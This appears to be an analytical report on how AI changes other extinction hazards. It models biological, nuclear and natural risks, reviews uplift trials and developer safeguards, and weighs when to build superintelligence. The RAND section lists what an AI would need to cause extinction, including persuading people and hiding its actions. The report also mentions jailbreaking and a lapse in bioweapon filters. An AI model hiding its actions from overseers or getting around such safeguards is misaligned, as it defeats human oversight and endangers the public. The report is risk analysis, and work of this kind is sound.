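*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how such conditions could arise. Governments might cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so the spraying has to continue. If it stopped, temperatures could rise by around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming at the time.

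People would have a strong incentive to keep spraying, and a broad international programme would be hard to interrupt. Baum and colleagues think that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped such a programme, because major industrial countries remained intact. A nuclear war or a much worse pandemic might stop it. The survivors would then be farming by hand, without climate science or trade, while the climate changed too fast for them to know what to plant.

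In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would quickly cool the Earth, partly offsetting the loss of the particles. Survivors could then face rapid warming as the smoke cleared.

For Baum and colleagues, spraying makes sense if the chance that climate change alone would permanently destroy civilisation is greater than the chance of a collapse that becomes permanent only because the spraying stops. Ord puts the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. If there were a 1% chance of a collapse large enough to stop the spraying, spraying would be the worse choice if the warming that followed had more than a 10% chance of making an otherwise recoverable collapse permanent. This assumes that successful spraying would remove the whole climate risk.

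The scenario shows only that such an outcome is plausible. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a society spared the harms of climate change might be better at avoiding collapse, which would favour spraying. Several countries could also keep the ability to resume spraying. But in this comparison the safety of a climate policy depends on the nuclear and biological hazards, so someone estimating the climate risk alone could choose the wrong policy.

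### What a record of extinctions could not show

Suppose a statistician hoped to measure dependence from records of civilisations on 1,000 planets over the same period. AI ended civilisation on 100 of them, disease ended it on another 100, and it survived on the other 800. What would have happened if nobody had invented AI?

Consider a hypothetical record in which AI destroyed 10% of civilisations during a period and disease destroyed another 10%. If none of the civilisations destroyed by AI would otherwise have died of disease during the period, the total risk without AI would have been 10% instead of 20%. If all of them would have died of disease a month later, still within the period, the total would have stayed at 20%. If the two causes were independent with constant hazards, it would have been 10.6%. The records are identical in all three cases because they show only which cause came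 first.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we cannot tell from the times and causes of death alone whether the risks are independent. Tsiatis gave each individual a potential survival time for every cause, meaning the age at which that cause would kill if no others existed. We observe only the shortest of these times and its cause. However strongly the true survival times depend on one another, some set of independent survival times would produce exactly the same pattern of deaths.

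The proof constructs this independent set by treating each cause-specific hazard as the hazard that cause would have if it acted alone. The resulting model reproduces the observed deaths exactly, so a good fit cannot confirm that the causes are independent.

An example shows how large the error can be. Let the probability of escaping cause 1 until age s and cause 2 until age t be

exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st).

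Setting t to zero gives the true chance of surviving cause 1 alone, which is exp(−0.1s), or 37% at age 10. With both causes present, the observed hazard from cause 1 at age s is 0.1 + 0.02s. Someone who assumed independence would add up this hazard over ten years and get a survival chance of exp(−2), or 14%, and could not detect the mistake from any amount of data on deaths.

The data still limit how much risk could remain after we remove one source. Bedford and Meilijson discuss bounds that Peterson derived for this problem in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. The remaining risk is at least the combined cumulative incidence of the other sources and at most the original total. If we remove AI from the standing example, the bounds over ten centuries are 31.7% and 85.2%. Assuming independence gives 50.8%, which is only one value in this wide range.

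Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give conditions under which explanatory variables can be used to recover the dependence between risks in two common types of model. Doing so requires data on many individuals who differ in the right ways, such as patients with different blood pressures, and researchers must still assume the type of model.

The data on human extinction consist of one individual, humanity, and no recorded death. Forecasts of the risk that would remain after removing one source therefore rest on assumptions about how the sources affect each other, such as how a war would affect research on pathogens. Tsiatis similarly concluded that progress on disease requires studying the biology more closely than the model of potential survival times allows. Smaller wars and epidemics provide some evidence of how disasters interact, but using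 it means assuming that disasters large enough to kill everyone interact in the same way.

### The Great Filter and unfriendly AI

Most dependence between extinction risks is positive, but James Miller proposed a pair that make each other less likely. The first is the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that stops almost all lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter would explain why astronomers have found no such civilisations. If it was an early step, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it is still ahead of us, almost every civilisation at our stage fails, and ours probably will too.

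Miller's second risk is an unfriendly artificial general intelligence that destroys humanity. Such an AI seems unlikely to be the filter, because after killing its makers it would probably expand through space to gather resources. If most civilisations built one, we should see signs of that expansion, but the sky looks empty. A filter ahead of us is therefore more likely to be something that stops civilisations before they build such an AI.

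Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, assumes that at most one of two dangers is real, and concludes that convincing evidence for both could be better news than convincing evidence for just one. A small invented model reproduces this seemingly paradoxical result. Each danger has a 10% prior probability, which leaves an 80% chance that humanity is safe from both. There is a 50% chance that our methods of judging such dangers are reliable, in which case they warn of a danger exactly when it is real. Otherwise, each warning appears at random, with a 50% chance.

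If only one of the two warnings appears, the probability that humanity is in danger rises from 20% to 43%. If both appear, our methods must be unreliable, because the dangers cannot both be real. We should then ignore the warnings and return to our original estimate of 20%.

The result depends on both warnings sharing the same source of error. If each warning instead had an independent 80% chance of appearing when its danger is real and a 20% chance when it is not, one warning would raise the probability of danger to 35% and two would raise it to 50%. The second warning would then be bad news. Miller's conclusion is plausible if a general tendency to pessimism explains both fears, but much less so if astronomers and AI researchers make unrelated mistakes.

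There are also reasons to doubt that the filter lies ahead. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg's summary of a joint paper, explains that we are so uncertain how common life is that finding no aliens should not surprise us. Not finding them mainly supports the view that life is rare and the filter is early.

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) reach a gloomier result by adopting the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that predict more observers in our situation. Let q be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand through space. A low q leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can appear, so their model weights the prior probability of each value of q by 1/q. If q was equally likely to be 10% or 1% at first, the probability that it is 1% rises to 91%. However,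 a low q need not mean extinction, because civilisations might choose not to expand.

We might not see an expanding AI. In Olson and Ord's model, the number of visible expanding civilisations is proportional to 1 − v³, where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This factor is 0.27 at 90% of the speed of light and 0.03 at 99%, because a faster expansion arrives sooner after the light that would reveal it. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, considers whether AI is itself the filter, which it could be if it destroyed its makers and then failed to spread. The two risks would then overlap instead of excluding each other.

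Even if Miller is right about the sky, we could not infer from it what would happen if humanity avoided the filter. Suppose almost every civilisation destroys itself with engineered diseases before it can build advanced AI. The sky would be empty whether or not that AI would have killed the survivors, because an empty sky, like the records of the 1,000 planets, reflects only the hazard that struck first. A civilisation that learned to control disease might then be safe, or it might later build AI that destroys it.

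## How advanced AI raises or lowers the other hazards

Advanced AI also changes the other hazards. The same system might help a terrorist design a pathogen and help a laboratory make the vaccine, so AI could raise or lower the biological hazard.

Let c stand for the capability of AI systems and s for the strength of the safeguards on them. The total hazard is then

λ(c, s) = λ_AI(c, s) + λ_bio(c, s) + λ_nuc(c, s) + λ_nat(c, s).

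A policy that changes c or s can change all four hazards. Its direct effect is the change in the AI hazard, and its indirect effect is the combined change in the other three. The total hazard is the sum of all four, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the change in the total. This report counts an AI-designed pathogen as a biological hazard. Counting it as an AI hazard instead would make the direct effect larger and the indirect effect smaller without changing the total.

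Suppose AI companies published their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that outside researchers could find and correct dangerous goals. This might lower AI's hazard from 0.12 to 0.10 per century. But anyone could then remove the safeguards, which might raise the biological hazard from 0.05 to 0.08.

Another policy might give AI systems wide authority over disease surveillance and vaccine production. A misaligned system would have more power to abuse, so the AI hazard might rise to 0.13, but the biological hazard might halve. All these effects are invented for illustration.

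| Policy | AI | Biological | Nuclear | Natural | Total | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standing example) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.191 | 17.4% |
| Publish model weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 18.2% |
| Let AI run disease defences | 0.13 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.176 | 16.1% |

Publishing the weights makes extinction more likely, even though AI's cumulative incidence over the century falls from 10.9% to 9.1%.

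A 10% cut in AI's hazard lowers it by 0.012 per century. A 24% rise in the biological hazard would cancel this cut, as would a 60% rise in the nuclear hazard. The natural hazard would have to become thirteen times as large to do the same. With these figures, a policy on AI is most likely to backfire by raising the biological hazard.

### Trials with novices

One fear is that AI could give untrained people the skills of expert biologists. Researchers call this "uplift" and usually measure it by comparing novices who can use AI with novices who have only the internet. Early studies found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant.

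*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that mimic the process of making a virus.

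In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

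AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

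The usual explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory performance is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that bad advice also contributed. One task began with a choice that participants could make on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people with choosing correctly, but only 29 of them used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those finished the task. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

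The 41% figure may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose well could also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI today.

### What developers report

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model between the two. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous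 models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

CB-2 matters more for extinction, because no known disease has come close to killing everyone, but the evidence about CB-2 is thin. In a review of the same assessment for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the human testing may have involved fewer than ten experts.

The AI company Reflection instead tested whether its new model, Beam, was more dangerous than Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with help from one of the two models. Beam's users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the risk that one release adds, as long as the rival remains available, but it does not measure the risk that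 all available models add together. Like the argument Kent rejected, it also has the weakness that each release makes the next one easier to approve.

These assessments depend on safeguards that can fail. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an eleven-month gap in filtering. The gap affected contractors, not the public, but it shows that s can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Safeguards also catch some cases, such as the five described in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying biological research.

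### Forecasts of epidemics

Trials measure skill, so estimating deaths requires a further step. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates under different assumptions about AI. The table gives the experts' median forecasts, and its last two columns apply the same proportions to the standing example.

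| Assumption | Epidemic risk per year | Biological hazard per century | Total hazard per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.050 | 0.191 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 0.250 | 0.391 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 0.208 | 0.349 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 0.067 | 0.208 |

If half of non-experts could make influenza, the biological hazard would rise by 0.158, which is more than AI's own hazard of 0.12. Safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase. They include protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering questions it should refuse) and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

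The last two columns probably overstate the extinction risk, because many of the extra epidemics would come from novices copying known diseases. If each extra epidemic were only a tenth as likely as other human-caused epidemics to kill everyone, the biological hazard would rise to 0.066 instead of 0.208.

It is also unclear how much the forecasters believed their own conditional answers. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the experts had held to their conditional answers, their forecast would then have risen to 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later panel of 77 forecasters gave a median of only 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

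This second panel made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI. Its median forecast was that 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median probability of a major outbreak to 0.2%. That median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

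An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from extinction. At 0.3% per year, such epidemics would average 0.3 per century. At that rate, Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics implies that about one in nine of these epidemics would end in existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100 implies that about one in 2,300 would end in extinction. These fractions differ by a factor of about 260, whereas the largest effect of AI in the experts' forecasts is a factor of five. Better trials with novices would do little to settle the disagreement over how often such epidemics would lead to these outcomes.

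### AI in defence against disease

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how well new variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues also describe newer models that designed antimicrobial peptides, small proteins that can kill microbes. In laboratory tests, 97% of the peptides worked.

Early detection could help too. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran a series of exercises on AI-enabled biological threats for the research organisation RAND. In *Infinite Potential* (2026), they proposed better disease surveillance and early warning. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina argues that AI is already changing how people build surveillance systems.

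The results for proteins are solid, but a company still has to test a drug, make it in large quantities and get it to patients early enough to limit the epidemic's damage. None of these works estimates how many deaths AI has prevented in an outbreak. The claims about surveillance are weaker, since they are proposals and an expert's opinion. The evidence for AI's benefits, like the evidence for its harms, comes mostly from performance on tasks rather than real-world outcomes.

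The expert forecast doesn't show whether the benefits are larger than the harms. The median risk with safeguards was 0.4%, still above the 0.3% baseline. But the experts were asked to assume that AI had given many people a dangerous skill, and were not asked to assume any comparable progress in vaccines or detection.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A leader warned of an attack may have only a few minutes to decide whether it is real. AI could analyse satellite and radar data faster, leaving the leader more of that time to think. It could also make attacks faster, and rival states might then give machines more authority to keep up.

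Better warning systems could increase the risk of accidental nuclear war. The rate of accidental war is the rate of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that each leads to a launch. If AI halved the number of false alarms, but officers trusted the system so much that each remaining one was three times as likely to lead to a launch, the rate of accidental war would rise by half. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because he did not trust the new system. An officer today might find it harder to overrule a system that had been right for years.

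AI could also make it easier to find the weapons that a state relies on to retaliate. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all four is one in 10,000. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 50%, the chance of finding all four rises to one in 16. The actual chance would probably be higher, because a new method that worked on one submarine would be likely to work on the others. A state that feared losing its submarines might launch earlier in a crisis, even if the enemy did not intend to attack.

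The same technology could help with arms control. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images can check whether a state is keeping to a treaty, and states might accept smaller arsenals if they could detect cheating. However, inspectors need only a count of the launchers, and a verification system that also reveals their locations could make deterrent forces more vulnerable by giving an attacker the information needed to target them.

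The evidence on these effects is mostly argument about how they might work. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, lists better data analysis and forecasting among AI's potential benefits and the spread of nuclear weapons among its dangers. Neither source reports a measured change in the rate of war.

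RAND researchers concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and humans oversee decisions. This reasoning is a sensible starting point, but AI could weaken human oversight by speeding up decisions, and weaken deterrence by making submarines easier to find. The historical record of crisis management and deterrence is less reassuring if AI changes the conditions that produced it.

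Even a large rise in the risk of nuclear war might add little to the risk of extinction. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. If AI doubled that chance, the increase would be only about a fifth of the chance they gave to extinction from AI. But this comparison leaves out a war's effects on the other hazards, including AI, since governments at war might deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

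### Natural hazards

AI might help to find asteroids, plan how to deflect them, predict eruptions or grow food under a darkened sky. In the running example, eliminating every natural hazard would lower the total hazard from 0.191 to 0.190 per century, and the risk over a century by less than 0.1 percentage points. Cutting the AI hazard by 0.8% would have the same effect. With Ord's estimate for natural risks, the benefit of eliminating them would be about a tenth as large.

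Astronomers have already found about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, so AI could help only with the rest. AI could do more about natural pandemics, which Ord lists separately, because defences against engineered disease would also work against many of them.

Protection from natural hazards would be worth much more once humanity had removed the human-made ones. But there is no hurry, because delaying asteroid defences for a century would carry at most a 0.1% risk of extinction.

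AI might make natural hazards slightly worse. If farms, power grids and hospitals came to depend on AI, a severe solar storm could do more harm than it would have done to earlier societies. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival provide little evidence about the risk from this dependence. Such a storm would still be far more likely to cause a collapse than extinction.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

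RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is unusual because it examines whether AI could kill everyone rather than just cause a disaster. It covers nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

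The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It held up less well for pathogens, although an AI would also have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industrial production of much more potent greenhouse gases might not. The running example's three other sources don't cover such gases, so AI could create a new hazard as well as raise or lower existing ones. The model would need to include that hazard in AI's own term or give it a separate row.

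Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep going without human support

None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

Vermeer's requirement for an objective is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic risk from AI does not require any intention to harm humanity, because a system could cause disaster while pursuing another goal. A human who wanted everyone dead could also supply the objective and use AI for the parts of the plan that people could not manage alone. The requirement is more convincing for pathogens, since somebody or something would have to keep pursuing the survivors.

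The report assesses whether extinction is feasible, so it provides no hazard rate for the model, but it does show how much is missing from the other evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone arguing that extinction would occur must explain why intervention, adaptation and attempts to preserve a surviving population would all fail. A laboratory study of novices can't show whether any of these would fail.

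### Whether the net effect is protection or harm

One argument that AI will make biological risk worse is that an attack has to succeed only once. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest form of misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. Companies can restrict their own models, but they cannot recall tools that are already public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 advanced biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those it considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Attackers can also choose when to act, while a vaccine takes time to make even if AI designs it quickly.

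People who expect AI to reduce biological risk can reply that defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps. Defenders also have more money and may have better AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. The public version has strong biological safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to the other. If such restrictions work, AI helps defenders more than attackers. Vaccines and early warning could also protect against pathogens made without AI.

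Suppose, as before, that 0.02 of the biological hazard of 0.05 comes from pathogens designed with AI, and that AI has not yet improved defences. Without AI, the hazard would be 0.03, so AI would need to prevent 40% of extinctions from all pathogens just to offset the danger it adds. If the AI-designed part grew to 0.07, bringing the total to 0.10, AI would need to prevent 70%. The argument that AI protects against pathogens therefore depends on defences improving faster than attacks, and on attackers failing to design pathogens that evade those defences.

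The evidence from 2025 and 2026 slightly favours the view that AI will raise biological risk more than it lowers it in the near term, because novices and experts can already use the models, while better vaccines and surveillance depend on slower institutions. It also suggests that safeguards could prevent most of the harm. It provides very little information about the longer term, when both attacks and defences could be far more powerful.

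In the standing example, AI also cannot lower the total hazard by protecting against other hazards. If 0.005 of the nuclear hazard comes from automated systems, as in the earlier example, a world without AI would have a total hazard of 0.046 per century. That is the most AI could remove, and it is much less than AI's own hazard of 0.12. AI could lower the total only if its own hazard were much smaller than in the standing example or lasted for only a short time.

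## When a dangerous technology would reduce other dangers

A world with AI could be safer than one without it if the danger from AI itself passed quickly. People who favour building superintelligence often expect this. Creating superintelligence would be a transition risk, faced once. If the superintelligence had the right goals, it could then protect humanity from state risks such as engineered disease, nuclear war and asteroids. Humanity would have to decide when to take the transition risk.

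Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using "step risk" for what Ord later called a transition risk. The forum page *State vs. step risk* explains that there is a general reason to end a state risk early, but no presumption for or against postponing a transition.

### A step in the survival curve

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg draws survival curves on a logarithmic scale, where a constant hazard appears as a downward-sloping straight line. If a transition leaves the slope unchanged, the chance of surviving to a distant date does not depend on when the transition happens.

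Suppose the transition to AI carried a one-time 10% risk of extinction, instead of the constant AI hazard in the running example, and the other three hazards still totalled 0.071 per century afterwards. Humanity's expected life would be 12.7 centuries if the transition came now, 13.1 if it came in five centuries and 14.1 if it never came. Sandberg suggests that we might want to put off such transitions indefinitely.

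The advice changes if surviving the transition lowers state risk, the ongoing risk in each century. If it removed the biological and nuclear hazards, leaving only the natural risk of 0.001 per century, expected life would be 900 centuries with the transition now and 839 with it a century later. Waiting a century would increase expected life only if it cut the transition's risk from 10% to below about 3.5%. Sandberg's rule is that a risky transition that reduces state risk should come earlier "if it does not become worse".

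Sandberg also finds that humanity has some chance of surviving forever if the hazard falls fast enough. If a hazard of 0.071 halved every century, it would add up to 0.10 over all future time, and humanity would have a 90% chance of never going extinct. If it fell in proportion to 1/(1 + t), the total would grow without limit and humanity would be certain to go extinct eventually.

### When delay pays

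Let w(T) be the probability that the transition causes extinction if it happens at date T, and λ0 the combined hazard from other sources until then. If those sources have almost no hazard afterwards, the chance of long-term survival is

exp(−λ0 T)(1 − w(T)).

A short delay dt lowers the chance of reaching the transition by a fraction λ0 dt. It raises the chance of surviving the transition by a fraction −w′(T) dt/(1 − w(T)), where −w′ is the rate at which the transition is becoming safer. Delay therefore helps while

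−w′(T)/(1 − w(T)) > λ0.

Suppose a five-year delay would lower w from 10% to 9%. The chance of surviving the transition would rise from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of 1.1%. The delay raises the overall chance of survival if the chance of extinction from other causes in those five years is below 1.1%, which means a λ0 below about 0.22% a year. The biological and nuclear hazards in the standing example total 0.07% a year, about a third of that limit. With those hazards, a five-year delay raises the overall chance of survival if it cuts w by at least about 0.32 percentage points.

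The required cut depends little on how dangerous AI is at the start. It is 0.32 points if w is 10%, 0.28 if w is 20% and 0.18 if w is 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes delaying superintelligence by treaty, cites two estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome: 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These figures suggest there is plenty of risk to remove. The case for a treaty also depends on how much risk the extra years would remove, and estimates of that are harder to find.

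The condition changes if a hazard λ1 remains after the transition. With every year of survival equally valuable, expected life is

(1 − exp(−λ0 T))/λ0 + exp(−λ0 T)(1 − w(T))/λ1,

where the two terms are the expected years before and after the transition. Delay now helps while

−w′(T) > λ0(1 − w(T)) − λ1.

A larger λ1 makes delay easier to justify, because the period after the transition is shorter and the years before it matter more. If w is 10% and superintelligence would eliminate the biological and nuclear hazards, the AI risk must fall by 0.063 percentage points a year for delay to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would only halve those hazards, the required fall is 0.028 percentage points a year. If it would remove less than a tenth of them, delay would be worthwhile even if AI never became safer, because the protection would not justify a 10% chance of extinction.

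### How safe is safe enough

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses the condition without a remaining hazard to work out when to stop waiting. If w falls at a constant proportional rate r, humanity should go ahead once

w = λ0/(λ0 + r).

In Binder's example, the AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so the acceptable risk is about 1%. The table applies the same formula to the biological and nuclear hazards in the standing example, starting from an AI risk of 10%.

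| Rate at which AI risk falls, per year | Best delay | AI risk at that date | Chance of surviving both the wait and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 10% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 54 years | 3.4% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 27 years | 0.7% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 9 years | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Delays are longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting only exposes people to the other hazards, and if it progresses very fast, a short delay is enough.

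Binder points out that most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept an AI risk of about 9%. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. If it lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, the government might deploy a system even though humanity would be better off if it waited. This worry is sound only if the government would otherwise have kept waiting, perhaps until a more careful developer acted first. If the risk was going to fall to 9% anyway, the government would have deployed the system then, and the technique does no harm.

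### McAleese's estimate

Stephen McAleese estimated this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving the problem would take about fifty years, so each year of research would remove about one percentage point of risk. Using Ord's figures, McAleese put the total state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times less than a year of research would remove. On these numbers, state risks are no reason to build superintelligence sooner. McAleese thinks they would not become significant even over a thousand years, although at that rate they would come to about 3%.

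Other dangerous technologies are a stronger reason to speed up AI. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and other human-made risks combine to about 8% over a century, close to his 10% for AI. If a safe superintelligence came first, it might help humanity avoid these dangers, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to survive all of them and then AI as well. McAleese concludes that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI, and that delay tends to be better if they are smaller.

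That comparison uses the wrong quantities, because the case for waiting depends on how quickly AI risk falls with time, not on how large it is. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% comes to about 0.09 points a year, so on McAleese's own figures a year of delay removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds.

However, the danger might not be spread evenly over time. Suppose a new biological technology will arrive in 2040 with a one-off extinction risk of one in 30, unless a safe superintelligence already exists. Delaying AI from 2039 to 2041 would expose humanity to that full risk, and would reduce the total risk only if the AI risk fell from 10% to below 6.9% in those two years. Delaying AI from 2041 to 2043 would not add to the biological risk. McAleese prefers slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, which could change the order of arrival without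 leaving less time to make AI safe.

A reviewer doubted that reducing the risk from AI from 50% to 49% would take as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%. This is a fair objection, but it is not a reason to hurry. If each year of research removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year would still remove one percentage point, but the best delay would rise from fifty years to about 120 because AI would stay dangerous for longer. The reviewer also questioned whether a safe superintelligence would eliminate the other risks. McAleese replied that it would almost by definition, since it would be safe itself and powerful enough to deal with the rest. But we cannot learn from a definition whether anyone will build a system that powerful, or whether governments would let it act. Another commenter suggested that states whose interests conflicted with the AI's might go to war against it.

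### The protection that a pause would forgo

If companies paused AI development for five years, people would go without any protection a superintelligence could have given them in that time. For natural hazards, this loss is tiny. If the natural extinction risk is one in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates, a five-year pause would lower the combined risk from AI and natural hazards if it cut the AI risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point.

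Human-made hazards are a better argument for haste, but less advanced AI might increase them before superintelligence could reduce them. The biosecurity experts' 2025 forecasts imply that biological hazards would rise once AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. To be worthwhile, a five-year pause after that point would have to cut the AI risk by about 1.0 points without safeguards, or 0.4 with them, instead of 0.32. This favours pausing before such AI exists and keeping any pause short once it does. Clancy describes a similar problem in science funding, where faster research could give terrorists new weapons before AI has produced defences against them.

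Much of the protection may not need superintelligence. Governments can already stockpile vaccines, require DNA sellers to screen orders and negotiate arms control. If they eliminated the biological hazard this way, a five-year delay would need to cut the AI risk by only 0.09 points to be worthwhile. Preventing pandemics therefore makes it less risky to wait for safer AI.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the opposite suggestion, that people should work only on aligning superintelligence and leave every other problem to it. This makes sense for some work, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster, but less sense for dangers that could strike before superintelligence arrives. In the standing example, the biological hazard carries a 0.5% risk of extinction over ten years, and no later system could reverse an extinction.

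Economists have a more general argument against slowing down. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, and therefore the hazard accumulated there. Stopping for good at any level with a hazard above zero makes eventual extinction certain. In one illustration, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, skipping ten years ahead raises the chance of surviving indefinitely by about 0.7 percentage points. The paper's 2025 version concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

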